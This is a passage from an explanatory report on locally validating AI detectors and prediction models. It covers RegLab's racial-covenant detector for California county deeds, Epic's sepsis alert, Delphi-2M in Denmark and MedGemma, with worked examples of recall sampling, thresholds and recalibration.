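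That assurance covers only covenants like the ones in the collection. If the people who compiled it relied on keywords, it will contain few unusually worded covenants. The roughly 400 covenants that Santa Clara's staff found by hand could have this problem, because the county used a list of about 50 terms. Some terms were broad, such as "blood", "servants" and "restricted district", so the list may have caught more than RegLab's keywords did. RegLab could run the detector on the pages that staff read, except any used for training, and publish the recall.

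Washoe County's collection is large enough to compare results by decade and type of scan. If the detector missed 100 of the 6,843 covenants, its recall would be 98.5%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. The reliability of this estimate would depend on how the students and faculty found the covenants.

A county can also search for missed covenants where they are most likely to be. The table shows an invented county where the detector has found 1,200 real covenants and left a million pages unflagged. Staff divide the unflagged pages into four groups and read a different share of each.

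| Unflagged pages | Number | Read | Covenants found | Estimated total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence between 10% and 75% | 500 | 500 | 12 | 12 |
| Lower confidence, but with a racial keyword | 4,000 | 800 | 4 | 20 |
| Others from subdivisions with known covenants | 20,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 40 |
| All the rest | 975,500 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for each group is the share of pages staff read that contained a covenant, multiplied by the number of pages in the group. The detector missed about 72 covenants, so its recall is about 94%. Staff read 3,300 pages, which takes 55 hours. If they had picked those pages at random from the whole million, they would most likely have found no covenants and learned much less.

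The last group is the most uncertain, because it could still contain up to about 2,900 misses even if reviewers find none in 1,000 pages. The county can reduce this uncertainty by taking covenants that people found by hand and checking which group each would fall into if the detector missed it. If none of 300 would fall into the last group, then probably no more than 1% of similar covenants are hidden there.

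### A validation plan for a new county

A county should first decide which restrictions it needs to find. RegLab's model is meant to detect those based on race, ethnicity, national origin or religion. California's list also includes age, sex, disability, marital status, military status and several other characteristics, according to the San Francisco Assessor-Recorder's Office's *Restrictive Covenant Modification Program Implementation Plan*. A recorder who relied on the detector alone could leave many of these additional restrictions in place.

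The RegLab team found a clause in Santa Clara that allowed a building "to be occupied by only one family", which it thought might discriminate by family status. A lawyer must decide whether such clauses count, and that decision could greatly change how many documents the county needs to find. Rewriting the model's instructions may not be enough to catch them, because the team trained it with one set of instructions and advises users to keep that format. The preprint suggests adding examples to the prompt or fine-tuning the model further. Either change would need a new test, so the team's statement that no further fine-tuning was necessary should not be applied to these other restrictions.

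Staff should then separate the handwritten records. Santa Clara's deeds were handwritten until 1902, and the public broadcaster KQED reported that county employees would search the records from 1850 to 1901 themselves. Yolo's archive also goes back to 1850. Other counties may have switched to typewriters at a different time, so they can't rely on the 1902 date. If handwritten pages go through the software, it may turn them into nonsense, and the model will probably output "no", just as it does for a readable page without a covenant. A county that doesn't track these pages could wrongly believe it has searched them.

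For typed records, staff can compare the recognized text with the original image on about 50 pages from each batch of scans. They should focus on the words in restrictive clauses, because a misread surname matters much less. In Santa Clara, switching to docTR for text recognition made the detector noticeably more accurate. Yolo's plan assigned text recognition to First American Title Company, and it is unclear whether RegLab's model was run on that company's text or docTR's. A county that uses different text-recognition software from RegLab should not assume that the published accuracy applies.

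The software also processes each page separately, so if a covenant starts at the bottom of one page and continues on the next, the model receives it in two pieces. Staff should include a few such covenants in the test.

The test pages should cover every decade the county plans to search and include local wording. Wording varied even within Santa Clara. A covenant from 1907 excluded "Italians, Portuguese, colored people or Spaniards", while most later ones admitted only white people, and a cemetery in San Jose reserved plots for "the human dead of the Caucasian race". The San Francisco Assessor-Recorder's Office notes that some covenants used "subtle and veiled language". Local historians and title companies may know of phrases that RegLab's team never saw. According to KQED, the team also trained the model to recognise where covenants usually appear in a document, so an unfamiliar layout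 could cause errors even when the wording is standard.

When staff run the detector, they should save its confidence for every page, which requires RegLab's full pipeline or some additions to its example code. Counting flags by decade can also reveal problems early. For instance, if the detector flags an unexpectedly large number of documents from the 1970s, fair-housing clauses are a likely cause.

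Staff should then check some flagged pages from each period, because a single random sample could contain too few late deeds to reveal a serious problem with them. If staff check 50 flagged pages from one period and find no errors, precision for that period is probably at least 94%.

The county can check recall by combining known covenants with the targeted samples described above. It should pay particular attention to declarations, which set rules for a whole subdivision. The preprint identified 412 declarations with racial covenants in Santa Clara, covering 18,871 lots, or about 46 each. One of them covered all 196 homes in the Southgate neighbourhood of Palo Alto. Missing a declaration is much worse than missing the deed to one house, although an ordinary recall figure counts each as one error. A county with only a few thousand declarations might do best to have someone read every declaration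 the detector did not flag.

It helps to decide in advance what result is good enough. A county might require the detector to find at least 95% of known covenants from each decade. If the detector falls short, staff could lower the confidence cut-off, rescan the worst pages or fine-tune the model on local deeds. They would then need to test it on new pages, because a cut-off usually performs better on the pages used to choose it than on others. The RegLab team chose its 75% cut-off by experiment, but does not say whether it used the test pages to do so.

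For the hypothetical county with a million pages, the whole plan might take one person two or three weeks, while reading every page would take more than eight years.

### What legal review catches

The legal review that AB 1466 requires should catch most false alarms. It can also catch smaller mistakes, such as a redaction that covers part of a lawful clause. Yolo's plan allows up to 90 days for this review.

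Counties can use legal review to measure precision with little extra work. The Sacramento County Clerk/Recorder keeps a spreadsheet of proposed redactions that lawyers have rejected and makes it available on request. If counties using RegLab's model kept similar records, with the decade of each document and the reason for the rejection, they could publish precision figures for their own archives. The records would also provide difficult examples for improving the model.

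But lawyers see only the redactions the recorder sends them, and they could approve every one while the detector misses half the county's covenants. Residents can report missed covenants, and AB 1466 also requires title companies and estate agents to help homeowners who find one. These reports usually deal with one property at a time, but a recorder can learn more from them by checking whether the detector processed the document, why it missed the covenant, and whether other deeds from the same developer contain the same wording.

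Too many false alarms also make review less reliable. At five minutes each, 119,000 false alarms would take a lawyer nearly 10,000 hours. With a very accurate detector, a lawyer who has approved hundreds of redactions in a row may stop reading closely. To check for this, the recorder could occasionally include a fair-housing clause among the proposed redactions and see whether the lawyer rejects it.

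Nevada has a different procedure. A law passed in 2023 lets a homeowner or organisation ask a court to redact a covenant, even one on a property they don't own. The researchers in Reno are also mapping covenants and building a public database. A false alarm could lead the database to list a covenant for a house that never had one, so someone needs to check each entry before publication. If the detector missed the wording that developers preferred in one town, the map would make that town look less discriminatory than it was, even if overall recall was high.

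## Medical models at new hospitals and in new countries

A county that misses a racial covenant can still redact it years later, but a hospital that misses sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, may have only hours to correct the mistake. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis, and many hospitals use software to predict it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals often install this software without testing it on their own patients.

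### The Epic sepsis alert

More than half of US hospitals use health-record software from Epic Systems, which released a sepsis model in 2018. The model is a statistical formula that calculates a score from a patient's record every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. Epic developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters. It is a closed product, although Epic says its customers can see the formula. Hundreds of hospitals were using it in 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test.

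Researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients with sepsis above those without it, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic's own documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

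The researchers set the alert threshold at 6, which the university's hospital had adopted and which was within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, a recall of 33%. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, with a precision of 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients the model caught. An alert might have helped the other 183, or one patient for every 38 alerts.

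Much of the gap between the two sets of figures may have come from differences in method rather than from Michigan's patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

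The timing matters because the original model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. Such a prediction is accurate but of little use to the doctor. In a later Michigan study, the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients received treatment or tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

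A model's performance can also change at a single hospital. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the change in patients could have made the model less accurate, but notes that even accurate alerts are disruptive when staff are overstretched.

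### Epic's reply and the second version

According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" configuration without the tuning a hospital should do first. Epic said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid-response team that wanted to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also argued that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients in time.

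Epic was right that hospitals should choose their own thresholds. But raising the threshold can't recover any of the 1,709 patients the model missed, and would probably add to them. Changing the threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. The need for tuning is another reason to validate locally, since a hospital can't tune a model without testing it.

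Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had each fine-tuned it first. To compare the sites, they found the score at each one at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
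|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the original at every site. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. No site ran the new version without local fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fine-tuning.

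Fine-tuning did not make the scores interchangeable between hospitals. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The model did worse at the two specialist referral centres. Wong and colleagues suggest that patients at these centres are more complex and more often develop sepsis in hospital, which is harder to predict than sepsis that begins before admission.

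Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospitals ran the model for more than five months in 2024, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. The test covered 198,494 encounters. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. A hospital that gets a different result from the developer's should therefore check that both used the same definition before blaming its patients or the model.

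By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Delphi-2M in Denmark

Delphi-2M estimates the rates at which a person will develop more than 1,000 diseases, and their risk of death. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues adapted it from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025). Instead of words, Delphi-2M reads a list of the person's diagnoses with their age at each one, plus their sex, body mass index, and smoking and drinking habits. It has 2.2 million weights, less than a three-thousandth as many as Mistral 7B.

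The team trained the model on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running study of about 500,000 volunteers. It then tested the model on 1.93 million people in Denmark without changing any weights. The model used Danish records up to the start of 2016 to predict diagnoses in 2017 for people aged 50 to 80. Its average AUC across diseases was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank participants, so it kept about nine-tenths of its advantage over guessing.

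The article also gives a higher UK figure of 0.76, but from an easier test that allowed predictions just before the diagnosis. The other two tests left a year between prediction and diagnosis. Comparing 0.76 with 0.67 would make the drop in performance in Denmark look much larger than it was.

Several differences between the datasets could explain the small drop. The Danish records had no information on weight, smoking or drinking, so the team treated those inputs as missing. The team also had to convert pre-1995 diagnoses from an older coding system. The Danish diagnoses came from hospital and death registers, while UK Biobank also includes family doctors' records and participants' own reports. UK Biobank's volunteers are, on average, wealthier, better educated and more often white than the British population. The UK test also included people whose earlier records were in the training data,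 which may have slightly inflated the UK score.

Shmatko and colleagues did not measure how much each difference contributed. The drop therefore isn't good evidence that diseases develop differently in Denmark, since some or all of it could come from differences in how the two countries keep records.

Delphi-2M had also learned patterns specific to British record-keeping. Some diseases appear almost entirely in hospital records, which are missing for some UK participants. For these diseases, the model predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, for people who already had a hospital record. In Denmark, where nearly all the diagnoses came from hospitals, this pattern could inflate the predicted risk for almost everyone with a medical history. The ranking of patients might hardly change, because most of their risks would rise together. The article reports that predicted rates closely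 matched observed ones in UK Biobank, but for Denmark it discusses only the AUC, which measures only ranking. A Danish health authority planning hospital bed numbers would want to know whether the rates matched there too.

Delphi-2M's developers published its code, but access to the model is subject to UK Biobank's data access rules, according to The Decoder's *Delphi-2M predicts disease risks for over 1000 conditions using health records*. Diagnostics World News (2025) reports that the restriction was meant to protect privacy, although Tom Fitzgerald, one of the developers, said it was "difficult to imagine" that anyone could identify a participant.

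This is a sensible compromise. Delphi-2M was trained on diagnosis codes and ages rather than written notes, so it can't reproduce a patient's name as some clinical language models can, but a rare sequence of diseases could still identify someone. The drawback is that a foreign hospital has to apply for access before it can test the model. Synthetic data may offer another option. The team used Delphi-2M to generate 400,000 artificial health histories and trained a new model on them alone. Its AUC on real UK patients was only about three percentage points lower than the original's. The artificial histories were no more similar to the training records than other participants' real histories were. A model trained this way might be safer to publish, but someone should test it with privacy attacks first, because the artificial histories come from a model trained on real ones.

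Being able to move the weights also made the Danish test easier. Researchers can use Denmark's registry data only in secure environments, so the team ran the model where the data is held.

### Who has to validate MedGemma

Google released MedGemma in May 2025 for other developers to adapt. *Automated HIV Screening on Dutch Electronic Health Records with Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the model, describes it as a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 trained further on medical text. MedGemma has versions with 4 billion and 27 billion weights, some of which can also read medical images.

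Google tells developers that MedGemma "isn't yet clinical-grade" for interpreting images and will probably need further fine-tuning. At its release, the company called it "a developer model that requires validation on the developer's intended use case", according to HLTH (2025).

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether a model is appropriate and requires them to accept all the risks of using it. Anyone who distributes the model or a version of it must seek approval from health regulators where the law requires it. Users must also cover Google's legal costs and damages if their use of the model injures someone.

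Google's terms prohibit using MedGemma in a way that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device. If Google reasonably decides that this is likely, it can end the agreement, and the user must delete every copy. A hospital could lose the right to use a tool that works well, although Google would have trouble enforcing the deletion, as with other open weights.

It makes sense to hold adopters responsible for validation, because only they know what they will use the model for and have records of the patients they will use it on. But Google's terms for MedGemma don't mention validation. A company that fine-tunes MedGemma and passes it on must include the terms and state that it changed the files, but it doesn't have to include any test results. A small clinic that adopts the modified model could therefore bear full responsibility for it without any record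 of how earlier users tested it. Google could require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish what they tested, on which patients, and with what results.

### Outside tests of MedGemma and a related model

*HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models, including the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma, on medical knowledge and reasoning in nine languages. Two medical experts checked each translation. The three medical models, including MedGemma, scored 13.6 to 20.8 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages. Gemma 3, a general model the same size as MedGemma, scored only 9.7 points lower.

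MedGemma may be no worse than Gemma in Zulu despite its bigger drop, because medical training could have raised its scores in English. Gemma's overall score of 65.3% and its gap of 9.7 points imply an average of about 58.8% in the three lower-resource languages. No open or medical model averaged more than 60.0% in those languages, so MedGemma was at most about one point better than Gemma. Its medical training had done little, if anything, to help people who speak them. The best closed models averaged 79% to 84%.

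The results are for the first release of MedGemma. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Mahvar and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version, which a clinic should test separately.

The audit *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift* found that MedGemma repeated the same X-ray reports much more often in one collection than in another. Five standard reports made up 44% of those it wrote for 575 X-rays in the IU collection, while the five most common made up only 9% in MIMIC-CXR. Some repetition is reasonable when many X-rays are normal. But the model's accuracy scores were similar on both collections, 0.47 and 0.43, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

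In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) tested whether four image models could detect tuberculosis in 12,200 chest X-ray records from four datasets, including collections from China and Vietnam. One of the models was MedSigLIP, a Google model for medical images that is closely related to MedGemma. For each model, they chose a threshold that caught 95% of the cases in one dataset and applied it unchanged to four others, one of which was a separate part of the same collection. The threshold still caught 95% of cases in only four of the 16 tests.

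The choice of comparison group also had a large effect. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced healthy people with patients who had other illnesses, the AUC fell by 0.075 to 0.306, depending on the model. In the Vietnamese data, the three medical models, including MedSigLIP, tended to give higher tuberculosis scores to patients with pneumonia or lung tumours than to patients with tuberculosis. Testing a model on tuberculosis patients and healthy volunteers would therefore be a poor guide to its performance in a clinic where almost everyone who gets an X-ray has a cough.

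Rewording the question changed the AUC in 21 of 48 comparisons, so a clinic needs to settle on its prompt before validation and test again if it changes the prompt.

### Ranking and calibration

A model can rank patients correctly and still give them the wrong risks. It is calibrated if, for every predicted risk p,

P(disease | predicted risk = p) = p.

If a model gives a group of patients a 10% risk of a disease, about 10% of them should have it. AUC doesn't measure this because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and halving every predicted risk would leave the ranking unchanged.

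Suppose a hospital develops a model that sorts patients into three groups, with predicted risks of having a disease of 2%, 10% and 50%. Of the hospital's 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and the predictions are exactly right. A second hospital also has 1,000 patients, but only 25 have the disease. The model sorts sick and healthy patients in the same proportions at both hospitals, putting 60% of the sick patients and about 7% of the healthy ones in the highest-risk group.

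| Predicted risk | First hospital: patients | With disease | Second hospital: patients | With disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 (2%) | 640 | 3 (0.5%) |
| 10% | 280 | 28 (10%) | 280 | 7 (2.5%) |
| 50% | 120 | 60 (50%) | 80 | 15 (19%) |

The model ranks patients equally well at both hospitals, with an AUC of 0.84 at each. But at the second hospital it predicts about 81 cases when there are only 25. A doctor there who told a patient in the top group that they had an even chance of being ill would greatly overstate the risk.

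The error matters most when people act on the predicted risk itself. If both hospitals scanned everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%, the first would scan 400 people, of whom 22% are ill, and the second would scan 360, of whom only 6% are ill.

Epic's sepsis model had this problem at Mass General Brigham, where a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found an average gap of about five percentage points between scores and observed rates, even under the sepsis definition for which the model was best calibrated. That gap was larger than the sepsis rate itself, which was 2.9% of encounters under that definition. The scores could still be useful for deciding which patients a nurse should see first.

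### A new threshold, recalibration or further fine-tuning

The right remedy depends on what failed.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it needs | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Which patients trigger an alert | Enough known local cases to measure recall | Wrong risk estimates or poor ranking |
| Recalibration | The risk attached to each score | The local disease rate, and preferably labelled patients across the range of scores | Poor ranking |
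| Further fine-tuning | Potentially everything, including the ranking | Many labelled records, plus separate ones for testing | Inputs that are missing or carry no useful information |

Setting a new threshold is the simplest remedy and often enough for an alert, where staff only need to know whether to check a patient. But the hospital needs enough cases to set it reliably. An estimated recall of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 50 known cases and about five with 400. At Mass General Brigham, the two smallest hospitals had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. A hospital of that size could collect 50 cases in about half a year but would need almost four years to collect 400.

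Recalibration keeps the ranking and corrects the risks. In the invented example, the only difference between the hospitals is how common the disease is, so one adjustment is enough. If a risk of p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), then

new odds = old odds × (local odds of disease / original odds of disease).

The odds of disease are 25 to 975 at the second hospital and 100 to 900 at the first, so the second hospital should multiply the model's odds by the ratio of the two, about 0.23. A predicted risk of 50%, or odds of 1, becomes 0.23 / 1.23, or 19%. The predicted risks for the other two groups become 2.5% and 0.5%, which match the observed rates.

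The second hospital would then scan only the 80 people in the top group, of whom 15 are ill. It would do 280 fewer scans but miss ten patients instead of three. If it can't accept that, it should openly lower its 10% rule. Leaving the model miscalibrated would have much the same effect as lowering the rule, but no one would have decided how many extra scans are justified to avoid missing one case.

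Moving a model often changes more than how common the disease is. If the model is also too confident, with its high risks too high and its low risks too low, the hospital can fit

log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds)

to labelled local patients. Changing a moves every risk up or down, while a value of b below 1 makes the predictions less extreme. As long as b is positive, the ranking and the AUC stay the same. A good fit requires labelled patients with both low and high scores, and the hospital should check the result on patients it didn't use for the fit.

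Changing the threshold or recalibrating a model can't fix it if it ranks patients badly. Akhtar and colleagues trained an image model on one tuberculosis dataset and got an AUC of 0.999 on other images from the same source, but only 0.629 on each of two outside datasets. The original Epic model had a similarly low AUC in Michigan. In such cases, the hospital has to fine-tune the model, find a better one or do without one.

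Fine-tuning can take more data than a small hospital has. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters to train Epic's second version, and its two smallest hospitals would each have needed about 20 years to record that many. The model trained on the whole group's records worked well at those two hospitals, with an AUC of 0.89, the same as for the group overall. Small hospitals elsewhere might benefit from training a model jointly with hospitals that have similar patients.

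Language models can sometimes learn from far fewer examples. *MOSAIC* (2025) tested several models, including the 4-billion-weight MedGemma, on radiology reports from five chest X-ray datasets. Three worked examples in the prompt generally improved accuracy and made it more consistent. Fine-tuning on one dataset helped further and sometimes improved results on the others, but the smaller fine-tuned models did less well on unfamiliar data. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own reports may therefore make it less useful to the next hospital, which will need to test it again.

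A hospital should first check whether the model still ranks patients correctly by risk. If it does, recalibrating the model or changing its threshold will usually be cheaper and safer than fine-tuning, which can introduce new faults into a model that was mostly working.

### A clinic without labelled data

A clinic may have more labels than it realises. In the Danish test of Delphi-2M, doctors didn't have to label anything because later records showed who had become ill. Hospitals can often identify past sepsis cases similarly, from test results and antibiotic orders. These automatic definitions can be wrong, so someone should check a sample by hand, as Dutta and colleagues did with 35 patients.

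If old records aren't suitable, the clinic can run the model silently and wait for outcomes. This works well for sepsis, which usually becomes clear within days, but is much less practical for a model that predicts disease years ahead.

Even without labels, staff can check how often an input is missing, how many patients would trigger an alert, and whether the model keeps writing the same report. Sorting MedGemma's reports alphabetically would have revealed the repeated ones. These checks can reveal a fault, but passing them is weak evidence that the model is accurate.

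A clinic can even estimate how common a disease is from the model's unlabelled output. If q is the share of patients the model flags, r is its recall and f is its false-alarm rate, then

disease rate = (q − f) / (r − f).

At the second hospital in the example, the model puts 8% of patients in the top group. With a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, the formula gives the correct disease rate of 2.5%, which the hospital could use to recalibrate the model.

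But the formula assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same as at the first hospital, which local validation is meant to check. If the true false-alarm rate were 8%, the model would flag 9.3% of patients and the formula would give a disease rate of 4.9%, nearly double the true figure. Regional health statistics or a small survey would usually be a safer source for the disease rate.

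A test borrowed from elsewhere can also give misleading results, especially if it has to be translated. *HealMed* compared machine translations of its questions with versions that experts had corrected. The experts had rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but correcting them still changed scores on individual datasets by an average of 5.8 percentage points in Zulu and 4.9 in Thai, raising some scores and lowering others. A Zulu-speaking clinic that machine-translated an English test could therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's performance.

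The best use of limited time is usually to label a small sample chosen with the model's help. As in the validation plan for deeds, staff can group patients by the model's score and review some from each group, including those scored as low-risk. A doctor who reviews 20 records an hour could check 300 in two working days. A sample that size could reveal a serious failure, such as confusing pneumonia with tuberculosis, but it won't measure recall precisely for a rare disease.

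Until a clinic has some labelled cases, it should use the model only where a mistake is easy to catch, such as suggesting which X-rays to read first to a radiologist who will read them all the same day. It should not use the model to decide that someone doesn't need a test, because patients the model wrongly clears may go home without anyone looking at their X-ray again.
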